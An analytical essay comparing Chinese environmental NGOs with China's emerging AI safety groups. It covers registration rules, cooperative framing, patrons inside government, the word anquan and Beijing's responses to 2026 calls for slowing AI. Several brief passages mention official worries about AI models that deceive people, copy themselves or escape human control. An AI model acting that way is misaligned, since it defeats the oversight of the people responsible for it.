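# Chinese environmental and public-interest NGOs as precedents for AI safety groups

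## What Chinese NGOs and AI safety groups are, and how they are registered

Chinese non-governmental organisations (NGOs) are non-profit groups that work on issues such as pollution, disease, schooling and product safety. The state decides which of them may legally exist. Independent environmental groups first appeared in China in the early 1990s. They had no elections to campaign in, and most had very little money, but they could offer knowledge about a forest that loggers were about to cut, what a factory was putting into a river, or how other countries had written their rules. Over three decades, some changed how officials dealt with dams and polluters, while others became unable to operate.

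Far fewer people in mainland China work on frontier AI safety than in environmental and public-interest NGOs, and their field is newer. Frontier AI safety concerns severe risks from the most capable AI systems, such as misuse for weapons or loss of human control. Like the NGOs, people in this field hope to influence policy by knowing something that officials need. Both face the same party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs), so the NGOs' record may help predict what happens to AI safety groups.

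### The legal forms

In Chinese law a registered non-profit is a "social organisation", and it takes one of three forms. A membership association needs at least 50 individual members, or 30 if the members are institutions; learned societies and trade associations usually take this form. A foundation is a body of donated money with a board to spend it, and under a regulation of 2004 even one that does not raise funds from the public needs 2 million yuan to start. A social service organisation has no members and needs far less capital. Private schools, care homes and clinics make up much of this category, but a research institute fits it too, and several of the better-known independent environmental groups ended up there. (Older writing calls the same form a "private non-enterprise unit". The Charity Law of 2016 brought in the newer name.)

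All three register with the civil affairs authorities: the Ministry of Civil Affairs in Beijing and its bureaus in provinces, cities and districts. Many groups must first find a supervisory unit, a government or party body in their own field that agrees to sponsor them. The supervisory unit vets the application before it goes to civil affairs, then reviews the group's annual reports and shares the blame if the group causes trouble. No agency has to accept the role, and an official who agrees gains little and takes on a risk, so agencies usually refuse groups they don't know. If every suitable agency refuses, the group cannot register.

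Under the 1998 regulations, civil affairs authorities may also reject an association if another one already does similar work in the same area. This favours the group that registered first, which is often an official body. An AI safety association that applied today would have to explain why China's existing AI societies did not already cover its field. The regulations also bar social service organisations from opening branches, so a successful group in one city cannot simply grow into a national one.

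The government loosened the sponsorship rule in 2013, announcing that four kinds of group could register directly with civil affairs departments: trade associations, science and technology groups, charities and community services. A joint party and government opinion narrowed the list in 2016. Among science groups, only those doing academic research and exchange in the natural sciences and engineering could still register directly. Among charities, only those providing poverty relief, disaster relief, or care for the old, the sick and the disabled could do so, and the opinion did not mention environmental protection. On paper, a technical AI safety institute can therefore register more easily than an environmental group. A group that advises on AI policy probably doesn't have this advantage, and local bureaus have considerable discretion over how they classify groups.

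### Ways around registration

Many groups have avoided the search for a supervisory unit to sponsor them. Some register as companies, which don't need one. Liao Xiaoyi, a former academic, did this in 1996 with Global Village of Beijing, which made environmental television programmes and ran recycling schemes. However, a company pays tax as a business, cannot raise money from the public as a charity, and has to explain to suspicious officials why a firm with no product is looking into local waste disposal.

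Other groups are part of a university. The law professor Wang Canfa set up the Center for Legal Assistance to Pollution Victims in 1998 at the China University of Political Science and Law, and the centre worked under the university's name and legal standing. This arrangement gives a group an address, students and respectability, but the university's leaders can end its work with one decision. Student environmental clubs have a similar status, since they answer to their university and are not listed in the civil affairs register.

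A third choice is to stay informal. Green Earth Volunteers, which the radio journalist Wang Yongchen helped to start in 1996, ran for years as a network of reporters and volunteers with no registration of its own. An informal group cannot open a bank account or sign a lease in its own name, and since 2000 civil affairs bureaus have had explicit power to ban unregistered organisations. The bureaus mostly leave these groups alone, but this tolerance has no formal basis that a group could cite in a dispute.

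Foreign non-profits come under a separate law, in force since January 2017, that puts them under police registration.

### Official groups and independent ones

None of these legal forms shows whether a group is independent. A government-organised NGO has non-profit status, but the state founded it, staffs it or pays for it. The China Environmental Protection Foundation was founded in 1993 with prize money that Qu Geping, then head of the national environment agency, had received from the United Nations. The environment agency launched the All-China Environment Federation in 2005, with serving and retired officials among its leaders. Both are legally social organisations, the same category as a registered village bird-watching society.

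The two kinds overlap in practice. Independent groups put retired officials on their boards, take government contracts and borrow official letterheads, and some government-organised groups have fought polluters harder than expected. But they start from very different positions. A government-organised group has its supervisory unit from the day it opens and can telephone the people it wants to persuade. An independent group has to earn that access, usually by being useful, and can lose it.

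### From Friends of Nature to several thousand groups

Friends of Nature is usually considered China's first independent environmental group. Liang Congjie, a historian and member of the national political advisory body, founded it with a few friends at a gathering in a Beijing park in June 1993. The national environment agency, the obvious sponsor, turned it down. The Academy for Chinese Culture, a private institution where Liang taught, agreed to house it instead. In March 1994 the group registered as the academy's "green culture" branch, which placed it indirectly under the Ministry of Culture. It did not register in its own right until 2010, when it did so as an environmental research institute in one district of Beijing.

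The agency with the most relevant expertise was therefore the one that refused, perhaps because it also had the most to lose if a group it sponsored embarrassed it. AI safety groups may face the same problem. The bodies that regulate AI companies have the strongest reasons both to want outside expertise and to keep it at a distance, so a group's first sponsor may be a science association or a university with no power over AI.

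Other groups followed quickly, and by the 2000s the published totals ran into the thousands, though these included many organisations that were not grassroots groups. The All-China Environment Federation counted 2,768 environmental organisations in a 2005 survey. Government bodies had started 1,382 of them, half the total, and 1,116 were student clubs. The federation classed only 202 as grassroots groups, and the remaining 68 were offices of international organisations. In 2008 it repeated the survey and counted 3,539 organisations, including 508 grassroots groups. Civil affairs statistics show 7,881 registered ecology and environment organisations at the end of 2012.

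Those figures count different sets of groups, so they do not form one series. The civil affairs figure excludes student clubs, groups registered as companies and informal networks, but includes official associations down to the county level. The federation's surveys included student clubs but probably missed small groups that did not want to be found. The figure of "nearly 8,000 environmental NGOs" in China is accurate as a count of registered organizations but far too high for independent groups, which more likely numbered in the hundreds.

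The same caution applies to the national total, because most of the organisations it counts run schools, care for the elderly or represent trades, and have never tried to change a policy. The Ministry of Civil Affairs counted about 882,000 social organisations at the end of 2023: about 499,000 social service organisations, 373,000 associations and 9,617 foundations. The total had fallen slightly from 891,000 a year earlier, after growing by more than half over a decade.

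### The AI side

Concordia AI is the closest thing to an independent AI safety NGO in mainland China. *Brian Tse*, a profile of its founder and chief executive by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes it as "an AI safety and governance social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore". "Social enterprise" is a label that an organisation chooses for itself. Chinese national law has no such category, though a few cities certify firms under the name, and an organisation that uses it may be a company, a social service organisation or a pair of the two. The label therefore does not show whether Concordia AI has a supervisory unit. A company answers to the market regulator and its customers, while a social service organisation answers to the civil affairs authorities and often to a supervisory unit as well.

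Tse previously worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025). In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview from October 2025, he said he had advised OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He then returned to Beijing, helped the Beijing Academy of AI draft one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and founded Concordia AI around that time.

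Tse described three kinds of work at Concordia AI. Staff advise government bodies and sit on national committees that write AI safety standards. They help AI laboratories and companies design safety procedures; Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, a large research institute, co-wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. They also organise international meetings and explain Chinese AI policy to foreigners. When the interviewer suggested FAR.AI, an American safety research group, as a counterpart, Tse agreed that the missions overlapped and said Concordia AI was also involved in a lot of national policy and standard-setting.

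Only a few people do this work. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior programme manager, handles relations with the United Nations and the global AI summits, and has been a writer for the international scientific report on AI safety that some thirty countries support, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad write most of the regular briefs in Concordia AI's English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. According to GovAI, Tse is governance adviser to the World AI Conference, held annually in Shanghai; an expert member of the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance; and an AI expert for a think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella body for the country's scientific societies. These advisory posts let him speak and perhaps supply a draft, but they give him no power to decide, and whoever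 granted them can let them lapse.

Beyond Concordia AI, China has little that resembles the field of non-profits in California or London. The host of the same podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, spent two weeks in China in July 2026. According to the notes to the episode *Nathan Goes to China*, the country lacks the kind of sector in which a few people with an unpopular idea persuade one rich patron to fund them for a decade. Universities do the equivalent work. During the host's visit, Tsinghua University launched an AI safety hub in its College of AI, and speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models to follow. Both are shared workplaces for safety researchers outside any university, whereas the Tsinghua hub has been part of a university from the start, the route Wang Canfa took to help pollution victims. There are also official bodies, notably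 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes.

Concordia AI is also the main source of numbers about the field. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous half-year, with 11 key research groups producing a substantial portion of them. The next edition, as Tse described it on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, listed around 31 groups that had published a few papers each. The 2026 edition came out in July. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), it counted 57 papers in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025, and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored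 roughly one paper in ten. The range given on the podcast, 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, is consistent with these figures but doesn't independently confirm them, because it comes from Concordia AI's own database.

The growth in papers looks real, but the number of groups is harder to interpret. One edition counts "key" groups and another counts groups with "a few papers", which may not be the same thing, so the fall from 31 to 28 may only reflect a stricter threshold. The figure of 20 out of 28 leaves at most eight places for state-backed laboratories, companies and independent organisations combined. As with the environmental totals, a rising total is almost no guide to how many people work outside official institutions. In its number of independent groups, AI safety in 2026 looks more like the environmental field of the mid-1990s, which had only a handful, than the field of 2005.

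Lack of money is one reason. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, summarised by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers have "basically no money" and few full-time posts to apply for. Chinese donors gave an estimated 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but nobody has worked out how much of that, if any, reached AI safety. Companies supplied more than three quarters of all donations. An AI safety group seeking money in China will therefore mostly be approaching companies, and those interested in AI safety are likely to be building the systems the group wants to assess.

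### When one group's experience is a precedent for another

A river campaign in 2004 is a useful precedent for an AI policy analyst in 2026 only if the same causes still apply. The most basic cause is the state. Environmental groups and AI safety groups both depend on officials who can grant or withhold legal status and who tend to prefer organisations they already control. The two kinds of group also use some of the same tools. Concordia AI publishes safety scores for AI models, sits on standards committees and convenes experts, and environmental groups did versions of all of this with factory emissions and draft regulations. The precedent is weaker where the tools differ. For example, only a registered social organisation may bring certain lawsuits, so those lawsuits are no guide for a group that is a company.

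The last condition is that these groups depend on technical credibility. A group with millions of members or a large endowment can survive being wrong in public. Friends of Nature could not easily have done so in 1994, and neither could Concordia AI now, because officials who invite an outsider for its expertise have no other reason to keep inviting it. Such groups need to be accurate to survive, but they also have a reason to stay quiet about accurate findings that are unwelcome.

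## Presenting advocacy as help to the state

Independent groups in China have mostly handled unwelcome findings by being careful about whom they embarrass. A group that tells a ministry its policy is wrong makes an enemy, but the ministry may be grateful if the group uses the same facts to show that a city is ignoring the policy. This approach, called cooperative framing, presents criticism as help in carrying out goals the central government has already announced. Chinese environmental groups have relied on it since the 1990s, and people who work on AI safety in China now write in much the same way.

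### How a group builds its case

A group begins by searching official documents for a target, law or slogan from the party and government leadership in Beijing that covers its own concern. Jin Jun, a sociologist at Tsinghua University, said in an interview for Dialogue Earth's *From smog to carbon* that environmental groups must first "explain how important their work is for national targets".

The group then looks for a gap between the goal and what local officials or firms are doing. The gap is often wide, because the central government leaves provinces and cities to carry out its goals, and local leaders have long expected to be promoted for economic growth. Ministries in Beijing know this but have too few inspectors to see many of the breaches themselves. An NGO with photographs of a breach can give them evidence that local officials would rather hide.

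Evidence alone gives an official a problem, so experienced groups also propose a remedy, preferably one the official already has the power to order. They also choose carefully which agency to approach. During a dispute over a planned paraxylene (PX, a chemical used in polyester) plant in Kunming, NGO leaders in Kunming and Beijing complained to the State Seismological Bureau about the earthquake risk near the site. Earthquake risk was the bureau's job, so nobody had to argue that the government should listen to nearby residents.

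The group also does not call for street protests or blame the central government for either the goal or the failure. Its wording matters too. For example, volunteers who measured fine-particle pollution in 2011 called their campaign "Let's monitor air quality for the motherland".

This approach assumes that the central government has a suitable goal and that somebody else is falling short of it. If the central government's own plan is the problem, a critic can't present the criticism as help, and expertise offers little protection. Censors silenced the law professor Lao Dongyan, for example, for criticising a national internet ID scheme.

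### Embedded activism

In a 2007 article in *China Information*, Peter Ho, a Dutch scholar of Chinese environmental politics, gave this pattern its best-known name, "embedded activism". The activists he described had close ties to the party-state rather than opposing it from outside. State bodies sponsored their groups, officials were among their friends and advisers, and some activists were party members, so it could be hard to separate the activism from the state.

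Ho also argues that China's limits on association enable activism as well as restrict it. They restrict groups that cannot find a supervisory unit. But because activists cannot build a large national organisation, they work through small groups and personal contacts, which worry officials less. This makes officials more willing to take advice, which the same contacts carry into government. Ho concludes that voluntary action could spread across the country this way with less risk of unrest, and so of repression, than through an openly confrontational movement.

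The claim is hard to test, however, because official ties can be said to have enabled a group that wins or restricted one that loses. Case studies do not resolve this, because researchers tend to pick well-known groups and seldom study groups that never tried to change a policy.

*Participation without Contestation*, a study in *The China Quarterly*, was better designed for this purpose because it used a representative sample of NGOs drawn in 2010. Such a sample includes ordinary groups that never made the news, so researchers can compare those that tried to influence policy with those that did not. The study concluded that NGOs took part in policy making without contesting the state's authority. This supports Ho's description of how groups behaved, but it is weaker support for his claim that the limits helped them. Every group in the sample worked under the same national restrictions, and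 no sample drawn inside China can show what activists would have done without them. The sample also predates both the looser registration rules of 2013 and the tightening after 2015, so its results describe an unusually open period.

### Green Taihang and the steel mills of Hebei

Green Taihang, a group with four full-time employees in the northern province of Hebei, China's largest steel producer, switched to this method from a more confrontational one. In its early years the group visited mills, documented pollution and reported it, which often brought it into conflict with the companies. Li Fei, who works there, once published photographs of dozens of furnace chimneys emitting thick smoke. The steel firms regarded the group as a troublemaker, and Li told Dialogue Earth that the early tip-offs had unsatisfactory results.

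Then the government told steelmakers to convert their plants to "ultra-low" emissions. Green Taihang went on photographing and exposing the same mills, but it now complained that poor management of production was causing air pollution in an industry under national orders to clean up. Its complaints about smoke had also become reports on a government programme. The provincial and city governments responded more positively than before, and firms wrote to explain what they were doing and invited the group to visit.

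A second national goal helped the group go further. In September 2020 Xi Jinping announced that China's carbon emissions would peak by 2030 and that the country would be carbon neutral by 2060. Steel is the country's second-largest industrial source of carbon, after power generation, and national and local policies had tried to restrict steel output since 2012. Li noticed an inconsistency in the figures for Hebei. The province had cut 120 million tonnes of capacity, yet its total had risen by 80 million.

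Green Taihang decided to find out where China's capacity replacement policy was failing. The policy requires a firm that wants a new furnace to retire older, less efficient ones, so that total capacity stays level or falls. Staff collected government data on these replacements. Because they lived in the province, they could also visit company sites and check what was there. They wrote a report on progress in the steel city of Handan and presented it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the provincial government. Two firms quickly removed blast furnaces and explained how they were reducing capacity.

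This was a real result for four people, though small beside an 80-million-tonne rise. The account is also Li's own, and the two firms may have planned to close those furnaces anyway. Better access to officials did not get the group more information. Whenever Green Taihang asked for steel capacity figures, the authorities refused, though they could lawfully have released them. Li said they refused because the numbers "could affect local stability". The local government would hear about individual firms breaking the rules, but it would not release the figures that might have shown whether the policy as a whole was working.

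Li now describes the job as building consensus with government and business, and says that "just identifying the problem isn't enough". An AI group could copy much of this method, but it would need a national rule specific enough to identify violations and some way of checking what companies do. Capacity rules set numerical limits, and a blast furnace is visible from the road. Because outsiders can't observe a training run this way, an AI group would depend far more on publicly released models or on companies that agree to give it access.

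### Silence, distance and small goals

Groups that work this way learn to censor themselves. Ho wrote in 2007 that activists deliberately took the politics out of environmental issues. Nobody can measure this self-censorship directly, since the evidence would be reports that groups never wrote, but some of the pressure behind it is documented. Staff who have been ordered to remove something can usually guess what would bring another order. In 2007, residents of Xiamen, a port city in the south-east, were preparing to march against a PX plant. An employee of a local NGO, Green Cross, posted information about the march on the group's website, and an official of the city's environmental protection bureau soon ordered the group to delete it or face serious sanctions.

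The approach also kept NGOs away from the people pollution harmed most. Between 2007 and 2016, residents of Chinese cities held at least 22 large protests against PX plants and waste incinerators, and NGOs took no part in most of them. Green Cross refused a request to organise the Xiamen march and adopted a rule of "no support, no opposition, no organizing". In Beijing, environmental groups stayed out of a long fight over an incinerator at Liulitun.

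Residents kept their distance from NGOs too, because the authorities treat an organised protest as far more serious than a spontaneous one. A leader of the protests against an incinerator in Guangzhou said that residents had avoided the idea of organising and insisted that they were there as individuals. He later founded an NGO, Eco-Canton, and offered help to people fighting incinerators elsewhere, but they weren't interested.

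Some groups tried to take a middle position between protesters and officials. Before a 2013 protest in Kunming, the local NGO Green Watershed promised officials that it would not protest in the street, and instead ran a workshop on how to defend one's rights "rationally". Nearly 200 people came. When the group tried to hold another workshop ten days later, police turned it out of a university classroom and then a coffee shop, and then banned such training. Leaders of its supervisory unit, the provincial science and technology department, had already visited repeatedly to warn it. About ten NGO workers still joined the protests, but as private citizens who did not mention their employers. They had reason to be careful, because an activist who led the march in Xiamen had spent 55 days in police detention.

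A further drawback is that groups reduce large aims to projects that officials will accept. A group that wants less steel production ends up checking whether one city has followed the rules for replacing furnaces. This can be sensible, because a small project has a chance of success and a funder can see what the money bought. But the skills a group builds this way may not help it understand the whole problem. Chinese environmental groups had spent years learning to check emissions from individual chimneys, and the country's carbon targets then required them to understand an entire industry. Liu Jinmei of Friends of Nature told Dialogue Earth in 2022 that the targets meant groups had to "stop looking at individual points and start considering complete systems", which she called a huge challenge.

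For an AI safety group, testing a single model is the equivalent of monitoring a single chimney. The group can feasibly test whether a chatbot will help someone write malicious code, and regulators can use the result. But it could run such tests for years without ever asking the separate question of whether companies should build much more capable systems at all.

### Results inside and outside official channels

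Defenders of cooperative framing reply that it got results, citing the 2011 air-quality campaign and the halt to dams on the Nu River. They also have a point that access let NGOs reach the people who wrote rules for the whole country, which protesters outside a building site could not do. Even after the environment ministry became less receptive to NGOs in 2008, leaders of Beijing groups could still reach some of its technical staff, the government office that drafted regulations, and the environment committee of the national legislature.

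But the crowds won quite often. The government cancelled or moved the project after six of nine protests against PX plants. About half of the 13 protests against incinerators succeeded, and only one failed outright. These figures probably overstate how often protests succeed, because researchers found the cases by searching English-language news, which tends to cover the largest and most dramatic events. Police also detained dozens of people in more than half of the PX cases, and moving a plant shifts the dispute to another town.

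Still, while access to officials could change a standard, street protest also worked in that it could stop a particular plant. Officials may have listened to polite experts more readily because they had seen such protests. AI safety groups lack this backing. China has had no protests against language models large enough to worry local officials, so an official can ignore a polite report on AI risk without fearing that protests will follow.

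### Anquan: one word for safety and security

Cooperative framing depends on finding the right official goal, and for AI the obvious candidate is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". The word appears in the Chinese names of both CnAISDA and the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. Translators have to choose one English word each time, and their choice can make a policy look closer to Western AI safety, or further from it, than its drafters intended.

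In AI regulation, *anquan* also covers political content. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued basic *anquan* requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public. The requirements list 31 risks. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, and later groups include discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. In the same document, the committee told developers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves. A company could therefore do well on *anquan* largely because its model refuses to discuss forbidden subjects.

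China's leaders have long asked for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. In a 2024 analysis, the Carnegie Endowment concluded from the context that they mainly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology, not whether the systems were technically safe. Ethical norms issued in September 2021 by an expert committee of the science ministry gave the first hint of more specific worries about frontier AI. These worries were much easier to see by September 2025 in the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Carnegie also examined. It covers both the misuse of open-source models and loss of human control.

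Whether this is convergence with Western thinking depends on the part of *anquan* in question. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that key players such as China have an idea of safe AI that diverges "in fundamental ways" from the one familiar in the West. This is compatible with Carnegie's findings, because officials added loss of control to a list of concerns that already had political stability at the top, and they removed nothing from it.

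The breadth of the word *anquan* is useful to AI safety researchers. Work on deceptive models falls under a goal that China's top leaders endorse, so researchers do not have to persuade anyone that a new category of danger exists. But they do not decide what else the word covers. A group that publishes *anquan* scores for Chinese models has to decide whether refusing to discuss politics counts as a pass, and either choice will offend someone whose support it needs.

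### Which AI worries sound responsible

AI safety groups can quote many official Chinese statements. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to superintelligence, has collected similar statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. One is from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at the 2025 World Economic Forum that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In a July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a speaker representing the Chinese government asked how to guarantee *anquan* once algorithms take part in decisions (People's Daily, 2026). An AI safety group can present itself as helping to answer that question.

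Risks from criminals and terrorists are the easiest to raise, because no Chinese official has to argue the other side. In April 2026 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University, met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other foreign researchers at the Royal Society in London. According to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice published by Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded, they signed a statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. The statement warned that within a year people with limited skills and no government backing might be able to use some methods of attack that only states have now.

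Loss of control is also an acceptable topic, though officials consider it less pressing. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks) could escape human control, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Like Green Taihang's Handan report, the test identified companies that fell short of a named goal, but this time an official body did the testing.

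Presenting safety as good for growth also helps. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, opens with the government's "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy. It says industry can develop sustainably only with a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel". Another respectable framing is diplomacy. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, wrote about AI talks between the United States and China for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. The Chinese version, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), argues that the dangers of frontier models cross borders and that the two governments should manage them together even while they compete. It notes that the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Zhipu have begun to speak publicly about AGI and to stress safety evaluation.

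None of these framings easily supports a demand that China build AI more slowly. Green Taihang could ask for less steel capacity because the centre had already said it wanted less, but the centre has said it wants more AI. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, so a researcher who asks companies to slow down cannot claim to be helping the state meet those targets.

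Until recently, though, people could make the case in the state press. In February 2026 a commentator for *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about AI far more capable than people. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran excerpts under the heading "Better slow than sorry", and the editor's introduction mentioned an open letter calling for a temporary ban on superintelligence. China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own. Zeng works for a state institution and was talking about a technology that did not yet exist, which presumably made the interview easier to print.

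### Beijing and the calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI developers to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea. Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous for America and everyone else. He urged the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to stop Chinese companies from evading the controls through smuggling or foreign data centres.

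Relations were already bad when Amodei's essay appeared. At the end of August, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused Anthropic of bad behaviour and set terms for the coming talks between the American and Chinese governments. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the account asked for proof that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. A few days before the essay, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

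The official response to Amodei came on 14 September, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The state-run *Global Times* had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" the day before, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The newspaper then interviewed three Chinese researchers, whose replies are summarised in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while also wanting to hold China back. Xiao Qian pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Eleven days earlier, Tsinghua had published her case for working with the Americans on AI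 safety. Her two positions are compatible, but by mid-September the press was using only her criticism of Anthropic.

Stan also wrote that China's commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of technological hegemony. This is probably a mix-up, because Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry used almost the same words about the distillation charges on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared.

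A third text came out the same weekend, and some coverage mentioned it alongside the American calls. It was an article on AI risk by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in a magazine published by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises the article. Chen warned that "hostile forces" could use generated text, images and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and on a huge scale, and called this a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". Chen also described AI that finds weaknesses in computer systems, foreign spies who use AI to gather data, and Chinese users who leak secrets by typing them into foreign products.

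Chen's article was probably not a reply to Amodei. InternetUA's *ШІ загрожує безпеці Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, notes that the article does not mention Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for a slower race, and a minister's article in an official magazine usually takes more than a day to prepare. Chen's article is therefore a better guide to the security ministry's own worries than a reply would be. It does not mention human extinction, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke observed in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chen did not want less AI, either. Cowhig's English version, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), describes innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement".

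### What remains sayable about speed

In September 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, published a piece titled *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* China is plainly debating misuse and testing, but its debate about how fast to develop AI was thin even before Amodei wrote, and has probably become riskier to join. Anyone in China who now argues for a slowdown will sound, to a hostile reader, like an American company that wants to cut off China's chips. Zeng Yi's reasons for caution don't come from Amodei, but an editor deciding whether to print them again would have to consider the resemblance. Concordia AI is more exposed than Zeng because it works closely with foreigners and lacks his backing from the Academy of Sciences.

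However, Chinese officials and commentators rejected only parts of the American argument. They attacked the export controls, the claim that Chinese leadership in AI would be dangerous, and the motives of a competitor. None of the three researchers in the *Global Times* is on record as saying that frontier AI is safe. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told ABC News that Beijing would ask what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while Washington was restricting China's access to computing power. That is a complaint about the terms of cooperation. A researcher in Beijing can publicly agree with it and still want limits on what companies build.

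Technical groups could also help with Chen's remedies, which include a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, more research on where AI is heading, and laws that cover research and development as well as finished products. The terms that the CCTV-affiliated account set in August may be even more useful. If China demands that American companies face safety, disclosure and audit rules, a group in Beijing can offer to help check that Chinese companies meet the same rules.

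A researcher who privately wants slower development would therefore do better to ask for tests before release than for a slowdown. If a company must wait for the results, a three-month test delays the release by three months. But the regulator decides what the test covers, and could devote most of an *anquan* test to the model's political output.

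## Relying on patrons inside government

A regulator is more likely to adopt an outside group's safety test if somebody in government already wants one. Chinese NGOs have put much of their effort into finding patrons, meaning officials, agencies or state institutions that protect a group or carry its proposals into government. Cooperative framing gives patrons a safe way to speak up for a group, but they also need their own reasons to do so.

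### What each side gets

A patron can act as a group's supervisory unit or persuade another body to do so. Spires (2011), in *Contingent Symbiosis and Civil Society in an Authoritarian State*, describes a media organisation that took two years to find a sponsor. Even then it registered only because a former senior civil affairs official telephoned the current head of the office. Patrons also tell groups about unpublished plans, pass their reports to people who can act on them, and sometimes hold off hostile local officials.

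In return, the group supplies knowledge that the agency lacks. It can also rally public support, which civil servants can't easily do against another ministry's project. An official who objects to a dam alone looks obstructive, so it helps to be able to point to sixty scientists and a run of newspaper articles. The political scientist Timothy Hildebrandt, who compared environmental, HIV/AIDS and gay rights groups across China, describes the two sides as co-dependent and argues that the arrangement strengthens the state.

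### When agencies disagree

In 1988 Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, two American political scientists, proposed a theory of Chinese policy making called "fragmented authoritarianism". Leaders in Beijing set a policy, but the ministries and provinces that carry it out each adapt it to their own goals, so the resulting policy is a bargain among them. Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, argued that outsiders had since learned to join the bargaining.

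In Mertha's account, the opening usually comes from an agency whose official duties conflict with another body's project. Its staff can object fairly safely because objecting is their job. They also have a motive, since an agency that never uses its powers looks dispensable when the government cuts posts. An agency too weak to win alone needs allies. Journalists are useful because newspapers that depend on advertising look for stories people will read, and many NGO staff trained as journalists and still know the editors.

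These allies then try to reframe the argument to give more agencies a reason to join. Sichuan province wanted to build the Yangliuhu dam at Dujiangyan, the site of a 2,000-year-old irrigation system. Officials responsible for culture had no grounds to intervene while the argument was about developing China's poor western regions, but once opponents presented the dam as a threat to the country's heritage, the Cultural Relics Bureau could object. Almost 200 media outlets came to Dujiangyan, and the province cancelled the dam in August 2003.

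People who lived near another Sichuan dam, Pubugou, did much worse. Between 50,000 and 100,000 of them occupied the site because they were angry about compensation. The government delayed construction by a year, blacked out the news and sent in police. Mertha attributes the difference to how opponents framed each dispute. A simpler possible explanation is that Yangliuhu's opponents had the support of a national agency with something at stake, while Pubugou's had only some sympathetic local officials, who couldn't defend them once the protest began. Three dams are too few to show which explanation is better. Kristen McDonald, reviewing Mertha's book on the same cases, objected that vested local interests still had the most influence.

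The theory seems to apply outside environmental policy too. Mertha's other case is Huang Fajing, who made cigarette lighters in Wenzhou and wanted China to resist a European child-safety rule. Trade officials told him lighters weren't strategically important. He paid for his own conference, invited the press, and gave it a title that recalled old boycotts of Japanese goods. In Mertha's account, he got an obscure technical rule onto the agenda of China's trade talks with Europe.

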